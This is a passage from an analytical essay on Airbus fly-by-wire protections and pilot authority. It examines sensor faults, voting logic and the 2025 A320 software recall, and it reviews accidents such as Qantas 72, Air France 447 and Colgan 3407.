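The flight computers had correct measurements in the accidents at Habsheim, at Bilbao and on the Hudson. When the measurements are wrong, a protection can fail in two ways. It can intervene when the aircraft is in no danger, for instance by lowering the nose in level flight (a *false action*), or it can do nothing while the aircraft approaches a stall (a *missed action*).

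A hard limit is more dangerous than a soft one when false data triggers it, because the pilot cannot overpower it. If a protection fails to activate when needed, the pilot keeps control of the aircraft but may be relying on that protection.

### Qantas 72: spikes that passed the filter

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth with 315 people aboard when one of its three air data units began sending wrong values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, traces the upset that followed to a fault in the unit combined with a flaw in the flight computers' software.

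The unit's processor sometimes labelled the value of one quantity as another and sent it out marked as valid. Investigators never found the trigger. They thought a high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but had too little evidence to confirm it. The fault had appeared on only three flights in 128 million hours of operation.

The A330's designers had expected a sensor to fail now and then. Each unit had its own angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the fuselage that lines up with the airflow, and the computers handled the three readings as follows:

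1. If all three agreed, the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed markedly from the other two, the computers ignored the new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
3. They then went back to the average. If a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, it could get through.

The first recorded spike in angle of attack was 50.6 degrees, while the true angle in cruise is normally 2 or 3. The average of 50.6 and 2.5 is about 26.5 degrees, so if a spike that large got past the 1.2-second filter, the computers could treat a level aircraft as deeply stalled. The median of the three readings would still have been about 2.5 degrees.

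Two minutes after the first bad data, the elevators moved 10.3 degrees nose-down, out of a possible 15. The captain pulled back on the sidestick within about a second, but the ATSB found that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it fell 150 feet. The load factor reached −0.8 g, which threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and again the stick had no effect for at least two seconds. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

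Giving the captain more authority would probably have prevented few of these injuries. The elevators reached their lowest position in the same second that he began to pull, and the lowest load factor came a second later. Even in an aircraft with soft limits, he would have had almost no time to override the computer.

The captain had already recognized that the data on his displays was unreliable. His airspeed and altitude readings were fluctuating, and brief stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding although the aircraft was near neither condition. He therefore flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display, but the flight computers continued to use data from the faulty unit. The procedure in the fault message was to change the source of the captain's attitude display, which did not affect the data reaching the flight computers.

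After the second pitch-down, the system reverted to alternate law, which on the A330 has no angle-of-attack protection. The nose did not drop again, and the crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 47 minutes later.

As a stopgap, Airbus issued a bulletin within eight days telling crews to switch off both parts of the unit if the same fault message appeared, according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011). Airbus then rewrote the software. The new version dropped the 1.2-second memory, checked each sensor's readings for oscillation, and rejected a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if it found a problem. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009.

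The flaw had caused one upset in over 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 per 100 million. The ATSB judged that this was within the limit that certification rules allow for an event of this severity, and thought a worse outcome very unlikely. The A330 could meet its reliability target and still contain a mistake that peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had all missed. When the FAA declined to require an override on the A320 in 1988, it relied on designers to foresee sensor failures. Airbus's designers had foreseen a single spike, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

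### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors against one

On Qantas 72, two of the three sensors were working, and better software could have used them to reject the third. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich had two bad sensors that agreed with each other.

The aircraft took off in rain with 109 passengers. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* reports that eight minutes later the first sensor's reading stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute after that the second's stuck at 4.6. Both angles were normal for a climb. Two vanes that freeze at nearly the same time in the same airflow will stick at nearly the same angle, so the computers had no basis for rejecting either reading, and the third sensor appeared to be wrong.

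The frozen readings were harmless at first. But the protection activates at a lower angle as Mach number rises, and an airliner's Mach number rises as it climbs, so the threshold eventually dropped below the frozen readings. The captain noticed that the band marking the protected range on the speed display was growing abnormally. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigator, the co-pilot also noticed this near 31,000 feet and disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend.

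Normally the protection stops lowering the nose once the angle of attack has fallen far enough. Here the measured angle could not fall, so the protection kept lowering the nose. Pulling the stick fully back was of limited use. This commands alpha max, the highest angle the computers allow, but alpha max also falls as Mach number rises. If it drops below the frozen reading, the computers will keep lowering the nose even with the stick fully back. *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)*, a post on a pilots' forum, cites a report that full back stick did not correct the pitch-down.

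The aircraft lost 4,000 feet in about a minute, but nobody was hurt. Accounts differ on how the crew disabled the protection, though in both the stick alone was not enough. According to a summary of BFU's report, normal stick inputs could not stop it until the crew had deactivated two of the three air data units. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* describes the crew switching off only the second unit, after which the aircraft reverted to alternate law and they no longer had to pull to keep the nose up. One unit could have been enough, because switching it off would have left one frozen sensor and one working sensor giving different readings, with no third to compare them against.

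Pen Test Partners, a security company, points out that the crew would have had less room to recover at a lower altitude. That is true of actions based on false data generally, but less so of this one, because near the ground an airliner flies at a much lower Mach number, where the protection activates only at an angle much higher than 4.6 degrees. If the vanes freeze at an ordinary climbing angle, the danger at low altitude is that the protection will not activate at all.

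EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and Airbus alerted pilots to the fault and the workarounds, according to *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors* (2015). Aviation A2Z's *Airbus A320 grounded amid software update* (2025) reported that an FAA directive in 2018 also required software upgrades to deal with angle-of-attack problems.

### Perpignan: the protection that the crew was testing

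A missed action of this kind had already destroyed an A320. On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after Qantas 72, XL Airways was about to return a leased A320 to Air New Zealand, and the handover included a test flight from Perpignan, in southern France. Three days earlier, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water inside two of the sensors froze in cruise at about 32,000 feet, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that those two sensors did not move again during the flight.

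One of the planned tests was to slow the aircraft until the angle-of-attack protection intervened. Air traffic control had refused to allow the manoeuvres in busy airspace, so the crew shortened the programme and improvised. They began the low-speed test at about 4,000 feet, during the approach to land.

As the aircraft slowed, its true angle of attack rose towards the stall, but the two frozen sensors kept giving the same low value. SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* confirms that the blockage stopped the protection from working in normal law. Because the two sensors agreed, the computers did not revert to a simpler law, a change that would have warned the crew. The aircraft stalled, the crew failed to recover it, and it crashed into the sea, killing all seven people aboard.

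The missing protection may also have made the recovery harder. Until the protection activates, the automatic trim can keep moving the stabiliser nose-up as the aircraft slows, and the pilots then have to push against that trim to get the nose down.

No computer overruled these pilots, who could have lowered the nose at any time. The stall warning also sounded. But they were deliberately flying towards a stall because they expected the computers to stop them short of it. A pilot in that situation may take the first signs of a stall to mean that the test is nearly complete.

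The crew could have discovered the fault without relying on the vanes. Their test document listed the minimum speeds at which the protections should act. A pilot can check the angle-of-attack sensors against the airspeed by calling out those speeds and breaking off the test if the aircraft reaches one without a response. Investigators noted in the French report that this crew began the test without calling out the speeds, a passage discussed on a pilots' forum by RegDep, ChristiaanJ and Huck (2010). AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports the investigators' finding that improvisation led to a heavy workload, which kept the pilots from noticing the jammed sensors.

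Covering the sensors, flying higher or keeping to a strict minimum speed would probably have prevented the accident without any change to the aircraft. But these precautions only reduce the chance that two sensors will freeze together. Six years later, on the Lufthansa A321, two frozen sensors could still cause the computers to reject data from a working one.

The same fault caused opposite errors on the two flights. A reading of about 4 degrees can be above the threshold when an aircraft is flying fast at high altitude, so the protection pushes the nose down, but it is far below the threshold when the aircraft is slow and near the ground, so the protection does not activate. If the Lufthansa crew could have completed their flight in normal law with both sensors still frozen, they would have landed without stall protection.

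### What three sensors buy

A designer with three sensors has to choose how many must indicate danger before the computers act. Suppose that on any flight each sensor has a probability p of reading falsely high and the same probability of reading falsely low, and that sensors fail independently. If p is 1 in 10,000, the rules compare as follows:

| The computers act if a high angle appears on | Chance of false action | Chance of missed action |
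|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 3p, or 3 in 10,000 | p³, or 1 in a trillion |
| At least two sensors | 3p², or 3 in 100 million | 3p², or 3 in 100 million |
| All three sensors | p³, or 1 in a trillion | 3p, or 3 in 10,000 |

Majority voting is a sensible choice for a function that moves the elevators because it makes both errors rare. Warnings can use a different rule because a false warning does less harm than wrongly pushing the nose down. According to the ATSB, the A330's stall warning in alternate law uses the highest valid reading of the three, which is close to the rule in the table's first row. One working sensor can therefore trigger the warning even if the other two are stuck at a low angle. Voting is impossible when an automatic function takes its angle of attack from a single sensor, as the 737 MAX's did.

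But the figures for majority voting are correct only if sensors fail independently. Suppose one fault in a hundred also affects a second sensor in the same way, perhaps because both were exposed to the same aircraft wash or rain. The chance of two matching faults is then about 3p/100, or 3 in a million, which is a hundred times the figure in the table. Halving each sensor's failure rate would cut the risk from independent faults by three-quarters but only halve the risk from shared ones. Adding a fourth sensor of the same design might not help, because it could freeze with the others.

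Failures shared by several sensors are also hard for voting to detect, because the computers treat agreement between readings as evidence that they are right. This is good evidence when the three sensors are independent. But if two have frozen at the same angle, their agreement is no evidence that the angle is correct, and the vote removes the only reading that could have exposed the fault.

A better check uses a different kind of measurement. Below the stall, lift is roughly proportional to the square of the speed times the angle of attack, if one measures the angle from the point where the wing produces no lift:

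nW ≈ kV²(α − α₀)

Here n is the load factor, W is the weight, V is the airspeed, α is the angle of attack, α₀ is the zero-lift angle, and k depends on air density, flap setting and the wing. If an aircraft slows from 240 to 160 knots in level flight at the same height and flap setting, α − α₀ must increase by a factor of (240/160)², or 2.25. A vane that doesn't move during that change of speed is stuck, even if its neighbour gives the same reading.

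Airbus's Digital Back Up Speed, available across its aircraft since 2021, uses the same relation in reverse, calculating airspeed from angle of attack, weight and load factor when the normal speed sensors have failed. This helps when an airspeed probe is blocked, but frozen angle-of-attack vanes would make the backup speed wrong. Comparing airspeed with angle of attack can reveal an error, but telling which measurement is wrong takes further information. On a flight like Lufthansa's, the one vane that was still moving might have provided enough.

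### The A320 recall of 2025

A fault inside the computer can move the elevators wrongly even when the sensors are working. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people aboard had minor injuries, according to the copy of the NTSB's text at NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

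The autopilot stayed on throughout the pitch-down. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the A320's elevators and ailerons. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue told the FAA the second ELAC had caused the movement, and that the airline replaced it.

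On 28 November, Airbus told airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running a recent software version, L104. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), a malfunction could move the elevators far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural capability. The A320's load factor limit is meant to prevent this, but a software limit offers little protection if the computer running it is faulty.

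EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025), the recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, or about half the A320 family in service. Most needed only a return to the previous software, L103+, which took a few hours at most. The FAA estimated that about 550 US aircraft might need the change, at three hours' work each. Most airlines finished within days.

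Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. Designers usually guard against this by having several channels perform the same calculation and outvote a corrupted one. Software can add another layer of protection. On the A380's landing gear, Daniels and colleagues stored three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could find and restore a damaged copy. Daniels suspects that the L104 software update made the aircraft more vulnerable to radiation by introducing a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of this sort, but presents this as a guess.

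Investigators have not settled the cause. According to the NTSB, Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a concern with the software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, still called a malfunction of the affected computer a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention solar radiation. It kept the ban on L104 but allowed airlines to fit later approved computers as well as L103+.

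Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the ELACs. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during ELAC switchovers, and their lawyers point out that the French notice mentions a switchover but not radiation. The two explanations are compatible, since corrupted data could have led to the switchover. The case for radiation would be stronger if Airbus or the NTSB had published evidence of a flipped bit in JetBlue's computer.

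Pilot authority made no difference on this flight, because the autopilot corrected the pitch-down before the pilots could have done much. Soft limits would not have helped either. The 777 pilots' inputs also pass through computers in Normal mode, and any fly-by-wire aircraft could in principle have this kind of fault.

After Bilbao, fleet-wide software allowed Airbus to correct a mistake on every aircraft within two years. In 2025 it allowed airlines to remove one in days, but it had also put the same vulnerability into thousands of aircraft. L104 was itself a safety measure, which the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes as designed to protect against loss of control in flight. Three sensors or two computers on one aircraft do not protect against a mistake in every copy of the software.

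### Does switching off the data count as an override?

The Lufthansa flight shows that a crew can end a false intervention by switching off air data units, but pilots who switch off only one need to know which sensors are faulty. If sensors 1 and 2 have frozen, switching off unit 1 or unit 2 leaves one good sensor and one bad one, which disagree, so the protection should drop out. But switching off unit 3 removes the only good sensor and leaves the two bad ones in agreement, so the aircraft stays in normal law with the protection active. If the crew switches off two units, it doesn't matter which, so a procedure that calls for two is much easier to use under pressure.

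When pilots switch off sensors, they may happen to keep a frozen one and switch off the good one. The stall warning would then rely on a vane stuck at a low angle and might not sound in a real stall, at a time when the aircraft had also lost its stall protection.

The switches may not work as the pilot expects. Airbus had to revise its procedure twice after Qantas 72. In December 2008, it added a step for when the crew pressed the "off" buttons but the "off" lights did not come on. After the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 later that month, Airbus told crews to always turn a rotary selector to "off" as well, so that other systems would not use the bad data.

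The biggest limitation is time. On Qantas 72, each loss of control lasted about two seconds, so the crew could have used switches on the overhead panel to prevent the second pitch-down, but not to stop either one after it began. The Lufthansa crew had 31,000 feet of altitude and lost 4,000. A crew at 3,000 feet, descending at the same rate, would have had about 45 seconds to understand the problem and find the switches.

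Switching off the data therefore gives the crew final authority only if they have enough height and know what to do. An Airbus pilot may have to find the cause before regaining control, whereas a 777 pilot can usually hold the nose up by force in the meantime.

At Perpignan, the pilots already had all the authority they needed but did not know that the protection had failed, so neither kind of override would have helped. A clear warning that the angle-of-attack readings no longer matched the airspeed would have been more useful.

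## When the pilot has the last word and is wrong

Billings's case for keeping a human in command when digital systems fail assumes that pilots will usually do at least as well as the machine would have. In five well-documented accidents, pilots had final authority and stalled the aircraft, broke it or let it get too slow. None of these pilots meant to crash. On two of the flights, the computers handed authority to the crew within seconds. On the other three, the pilots had held it since take-off.

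### Air France 447: authority without airspeed

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that the aircraft uses to measure airspeed, and the speed readings stopped agreeing. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight computers reverted to alternate law, without angle-of-attack protection. BEA's final report gives this sequence:

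| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot in the right seat takes control and pulls back. The stall warning soon sounds briefly, twice. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law. |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots and is near 37,000 feet. |
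| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back. |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The angle of attack passes 40 degrees, the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the warning stops. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends. Nobody survives. |

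The original fault, a wrong speed reading, lasted no more than about a minute on any display. Alternate law would have kept the aircraft close to level flight if the pilot had made no pitch inputs, so he needed only moderate inputs, mainly to keep the wings level. Instead, he raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

Near its ceiling, an airliner can climb that fast only by giving up speed. If thrust just balances drag, a climb of height h changes the speed from v₁ to v₂ as follows:

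v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

An A330 cruising at this height and Mach 0.8 has a true airspeed of about 461 knots, or 237 m/s. A climb of 3,000 feet, or 914 m, reduces that to about 196 m/s. On the pilots' displays, which show lower figures in thin air, the speed would fall from 272 to about 205 knots. BEA put the stall warning speed in cruise about 40 knots below the aircraft's speed, so this climb uses up the whole margin. The actual speed near the top was 185 knots, below this estimate partly because thrust was less than level flight required when the climb began.

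The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because so little airflow may not turn the vanes reliably. The warning stopped, although the aircraft was still in a full stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, which silenced it. BEA thought it was already too late to recover by then, so the warning's logic probably did not cause the crash, but it made the stall harder for the returning captain to recognise.

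BEA could not establish why the pilot kept pulling, but it suggested several reasons:

- The blocked probes made the altitude display drop by about 300 feet, and he may have wanted to climb back.
- He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots learned to fear overspeed, and he said he had the impression that they "have speed".
- The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back. Just before the long stall warning, it was calling for a climb.
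- He may have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off.

The other co-pilot told him several times to descend, but could not easily see what he was doing with his sidestick because the two sticks were not linked. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before. The BEA found that they never applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Yet none of the earlier events that Airbus and Air France knew of involved a large departure from the flight path. This is evidence that pilots can be an adequate last resort, although those crews seem to have stayed safe by changing little rather than by diagnosing the fault.

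### AirAsia 8501: a reset that removed the protections

On 28 December 2014, an AirAsia A320 was cruising at 32,000 feet from Surabaya to Singapore with 162 people aboard. According to Indonesia's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2015), a cracked solder joint caused repeated failures of the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. After each of the first three warnings, the crew followed the procedure, using buttons on the overhead panel to turn two computers off and on again, one at a time.

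After the fourth warning, the flight recorder showed the pattern produced by pulling those computers' circuit breakers. AeroInside's *Indonesia Asia A320 over Java Sea on Dec 28th 2014* reports that the captain had encountered the same fault three days earlier, and that maintenance workers had reset the computers with the circuit breakers while that aircraft was on the ground. But in flight, losing both computers disconnected the autopilot and autothrust, put the aircraft into alternate law and moved the rudder 2 degrees to the left.

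The aircraft rolled left at 6 degrees per second. Neither pilot used the sidestick for nine seconds, and the bank reached 54 degrees. The first officer then pulled the stick back, mostly as far as it would go, until the recording ended almost four minutes later. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet at up to 11,000 feet per minute, stalled and fell into the sea, killing everyone aboard.

The crew had in effect overridden the stall protection by accident. The aircraft lost that protection, as it does when a crew switches off two air data units, but on this flight the protection had not been malfunctioning. The stall warning sounded almost continuously to the end, so the aircraft was apparently still measuring its angle of attack.

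The captain moved his stick too, but the computers added the two pilots' inputs, as at Bilbao. If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes halfway forward, the result is still half a pull. The captain could have cut off the first officer's stick by holding down a takeover button. AVweb's *Air Asia Report* says he failed to take over, and that the first officer pulled back after misunderstanding his instruction to "pull down". The captain had more than 20,000 flying hours, but his experience could not help much while the first officer kept pulling back.

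### Colgan 3407: pulling against the stick pusher

Colgan Air's Q400, a turboprop with conventional controls, had no hard limits, only a stick shaker and a stick pusher, both of which the pilot could overpower. On 12 February 2009, the aircraft was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its speed fell by 50 knots in 21 seconds. According to the NTSB, the shaker started at 131 knots and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled the nose up to 19 degrees and the wing stalled. The pusher activated three times, and he pulled against it. All 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died.

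The aircraft probably still had some margin above the stall when the warning began at 131 knots. FlightGlobal described a switch that makes the stall warning start at a speed 20 knots higher, and the crew had it on for icing conditions. Without it, the warning would have started at about 111 knots. At 131 knots, the wing could produce about (131/111)², or 1.4, times the aircraft's weight before reaching the ordinary warning. The crew could probably have recovered by adding power and easing the nose down, but pulling back stalled the wing.

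The NTSB concluded that the captain's inputs went against his training and were consistent with "startle and confusion", as Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash* reports. He did not recognise that the pusher was doing what a stall recovery required. But NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) notes that the training did not fully prepare pilots for an unexpected stall and did not cover recovery from a full one. Pilots in earlier accidents had also responded incorrectly to the pusher.

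This accident is strong evidence for a hard limit on angle of attack. The warning and the pusher both worked, the correct action was to lower the nose, and nothing outside the aircraft gave the captain a reason to pull. A soft limit depends on the pilot understanding why the column is pushing back. A pilot who is already confused can mistake the pusher's movement of the column for another problem to fight.

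The accident also weakens the idea that linked controls are enough to stop one pilot's mistake. The Q400's two columns normally move together, so the first officer could have seen and felt the captain's pull, but did not stop it.

### American 587: an unsafe sequence of rudder inputs

The pilots of American 587 had a different kind of authority, over the rudder. On 12 November 2001, their A300-600, an Airbus without fly-by-wire, flew into the wake of another airliner shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals one way and then the other several times, and the fin broke off. The aircraft crashed into a residential area, killing 260 people aboard and five on the ground (NTSB, 2004). The report attributed the loss of the fin to rudder inputs that were "unnecessary and excessive".

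Reversing the rudder is dangerous because two forces can add up:

1. The pilot pushes one pedal, and the rudder swings the nose to that side.
2. The aircraft now flies slightly sideways, so air presses against the side of the fin. This force partly cancels the force from the rudder.
3. The pilot pushes the other pedal before the aircraft has straightened. The rudder's force now acts in the same direction as the sideways airflow, and the load on the fin grows.
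4. Each further reversal, if badly timed, can make the next swing larger.

The A300-600 already had a limiter that restricted how far the rudder could move at high speed, but not how often the pilot could reverse it. The limiter also shortened the travel of the pedals, so a small push commanded all the rudder available.

The NTSB named the rudder system's design and American Airlines' training as contributing factors, but disagreed internally about which to list first. The staff's draft put the training first, and two board members voted against reversing the order, according to a later NTSB letter (2004). AIN's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007) adds that Airbus and American had long disagreed.

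American Airlines' course was meant to teach pilots to recover from upsets. But Katz, who edits a newsletter on accident investigations, reports that the NTSB found one of the course's simulator exercises unrealistic. Pilots could learn control habits that worked in the simulator but were dangerous in a real aircraft. So more emergency training does not necessarily make pilots a better last resort, because it can teach them a harmful response and make them confident enough to use it.

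In principle, designers could safely prevent pilots from rapidly reversing the rudder. The NTSB found that pilots don't need alternating full rudder inputs to control an airliner, and its investigators said pilots should use the rudder only for crosswind landings and engine failures. Such a limit would therefore deprive pilots of much less useful control than a limit on load factor might. But a hard limit helps only against dangers its designers have thought of, and the A320's limits on load factor, pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack would not have protected the fin.

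### Asiana 214: waiting for an autothrottle that had stopped helping

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana 777 with 307 people aboard was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain learning the 777 under an instructor, according to AOPA. Both expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow, but their own actions had stopped it from doing so:

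1. The pilot selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. AIN's *Asiana 214* explains that this commanded a climb to 3,000 feet, an altitude the crew had set earlier.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. As Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214* describes, this put the autothrottle in "hold" mode, in which it no longer controls airspeed.
3. He asked for the flight directors to be off. The crew never had both off at the same time, which, according to NTSB, would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed.
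4. At about 500 feet, the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet per minute with the throttles still at idle. The instructor said "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, 27 knots below the target, and added thrust.

The pilots pulled the column fully back, but the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) reports that three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured.

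The pilot's expectation about automatic thrust may have come from flying Airbus aircraft, but his instructor shared it, so Airbus experience cannot be the whole explanation. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained speed even in hold mode, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014). The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the approach, but said complex automation and inadequate descriptions in Boeing's documentation had made the mistake more likely.

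An Airbus's alpha floor, which adds full thrust near the stall, might have helped, but perhaps not enough. If the target of 137 knots was between 1.23 and 1.3 times the stalling speed, the aircraft would have stalled at about 105 to 111 knots. An alpha floor set at 1.08 times the stalling speed would have activated at about 114 to 120 knots. The aircraft was at 110 knots when it passed 90 feet, so the extra thrust would probably have started only shortly before that, and the engines needed several seconds to respond. A system that held the selected speed would have acted much earlier.

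This accident is weak evidence about whether pilots should be able to override a limit, because these pilots were not trying to override anything. They could have added thrust at any point in the approach but did not notice in time that they needed to.

### Would a hard limit have saved Air France 447?

The simplest lesson from Air France 447 is that a working hard limit would have prevented the stall. Colgan 3407 and AirAsia 8501 strengthen the case for such limits, because pilots on those flights made the same mistake of pulling back during a stall. The three accidents happened within six years, on three types of aircraft.

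The A330 lost its angle-of-attack limit because its computers had rejected the airspeed data as unreliable. Anyone who argues that a hard limit would have helped has to explain how the computers could have kept it working. The ice had not blocked the angle-of-attack vanes, and the stall warning was still using them. But the safe angle of attack falls as Mach number rises, and the Mach reading depended on the blocked probes. In BEA's worked example, blockage makes an A330 flying at Mach 0.8 show a reading of Mach 0.3. A computer using that reading would set the limit for slow flight, where the wing can reach a higher angle before it stalls.

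Such a limit would have acted late, perhaps after the stall began, but it could probably have kept the angle of attack far below 40 degrees. The risk is that computers with less reliable data will wrongly lower the nose, as happened on Qantas 72. Airbus has still moved partway in this direction since 2020 by adding protections in alternate law.

The argument for keeping a limit is stronger for AirAsia 8501. The computers that lost power were not the ones that calculate pitch commands, and the angle-of-attack readings apparently remained usable. If the stall protection had stayed active after the reset, the aircraft would probably not have stalled when the first officer pulled the sidestick fully back.

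### Did reliance on automation leave the crews unready?

Critics of hard limits draw a different lesson from Air France 447. They argue that pilots who rely on protections lose the skill and alertness to fly without them, and then have to fly that way without warning in the worst conditions. The evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns automation in general more than hard limits.

Startle explains only the first few seconds. KNKT's review cites Thackray and Touchstone (1970), who found that a startle reflex disrupts a skilled task but that performance returns to normal within five to ten seconds. That could account for the nine seconds without a stick input on AirAsia 8501 and the first sharp pull on Air France 447, but not for minutes of pulling. BEA likewise found the Air France pilot's initial reaction fairly easy to understand, but not its persistence. Fear and confusion can last much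 longer than the reflex, especially if nothing the pilot tries seems to work.

Startle also affects pilots of aircraft without hard limits, as Colgan 3407 shows. But the Air France crew also had to handle controls that changed just as the crew took over. In pitch, the stick still commanded load factor. In roll, it now moved the control surfaces directly, and the pilot overcorrected, moving the stick almost from stop to stop. BEA thought the difference between the two axes might have contributed to his strong pull on the stick.

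The evidence suggests that the pilots lacked practice in manual flying. In the previous 30 days, the co-pilot who was flying had logged 61 hours but only one landing, and his colleague 39 hours and two landings. Neither had trained in manual flying at high altitude. An internal Air France review had found poor handling skills among some long-haul pilots and some pilots whom airlines had trained from scratch.

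The protections' role in causing the problem is less clear. BEA did not compare these pilots with crews of conventional aircraft, and Boeing pilots also normally cruise on autopilot. "Skill loss" may also be the wrong description, because the co-pilots had never practised the skill they needed most. They had practised for unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but the exercise did not include the many failure messages they faced over the Atlantic.

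BEA's findings on what pilots expected are more relevant to hard limits. It thought the pilot might have shared a "common belief that the aeroplane could not stall", in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him. The co-pilots' simulator exercises on stalls had focused particularly on how the protections worked in normal law. The aircraft had also entered a form of alternate law without speed stability, which would have warned him that it was slowing. BEA thought the absence of this cue might have helped to hide the approaching stall. A hard limit was partly responsible for this, since regulators had accepted the lack of speed stability only because of the protections.

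A 777 might not have done much better after the same fault, because it also loses its envelope protection without air data. Its linked columns would have shown the second pilot that the first was pulling back, but the Colgan accident suggests this might not have been enough.

Pilots had also been taught an unsuitable technique for stalls. According to FAA guidance that KNKT reproduces, they practised only the approach to a stall, and learned to power out of it while losing as little height as possible. At high altitude the engines have little thrust to spare, and on aircraft with engines under the wings, adding thrust raises the nose. The Air France pilot selected full thrust when the long stall warning began. The FAA and the main manufacturers, including Airbus and Boeing, later agreed on a single procedure that starts by lowering the nose. The flawed training affected pilots of both Airbus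 and Boeing aircraft, whatever limits the designers had chosen.

Hard limits can prevent most stalls and still make crews worse at handling the rest. Suppose the protection is working 99 times out of 100 when a pilot pulls back too hard. Dependence on it would have to make a stall 100 times likelier in the remaining case to cancel the benefit. But the failures that remove the protection may confuse pilots into pulling back, as they seem to have done on both Airbus flights. If the protection were missing in one dangerous pull out of five, a fivefold increase in the chance of a stall would cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured how often the protection is missing in a dangerous pull or how much dependence raises the risk, but the benefit is large enough that dependence would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh it.

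Airlines can also reduce this harm without giving up the limits. BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying, approaches to stalls and stall recovery, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, because the A330 pilots had no direct reading of that angle, which would have revealed the stall.

Responsibility for Air France 447 is still in dispute. On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. A lower court had acquitted them three years earlier, according to The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case*. Both companies said they would appeal the new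 verdict, Newsday (2026) reports. The verdict seems to conflict with the idea that whoever has final authority is responsible, because the control surfaces had followed the pilots' inputs throughout the flight's last four minutes.

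## Authority on paper and authority in practice: Nagoya and the 737 MAX

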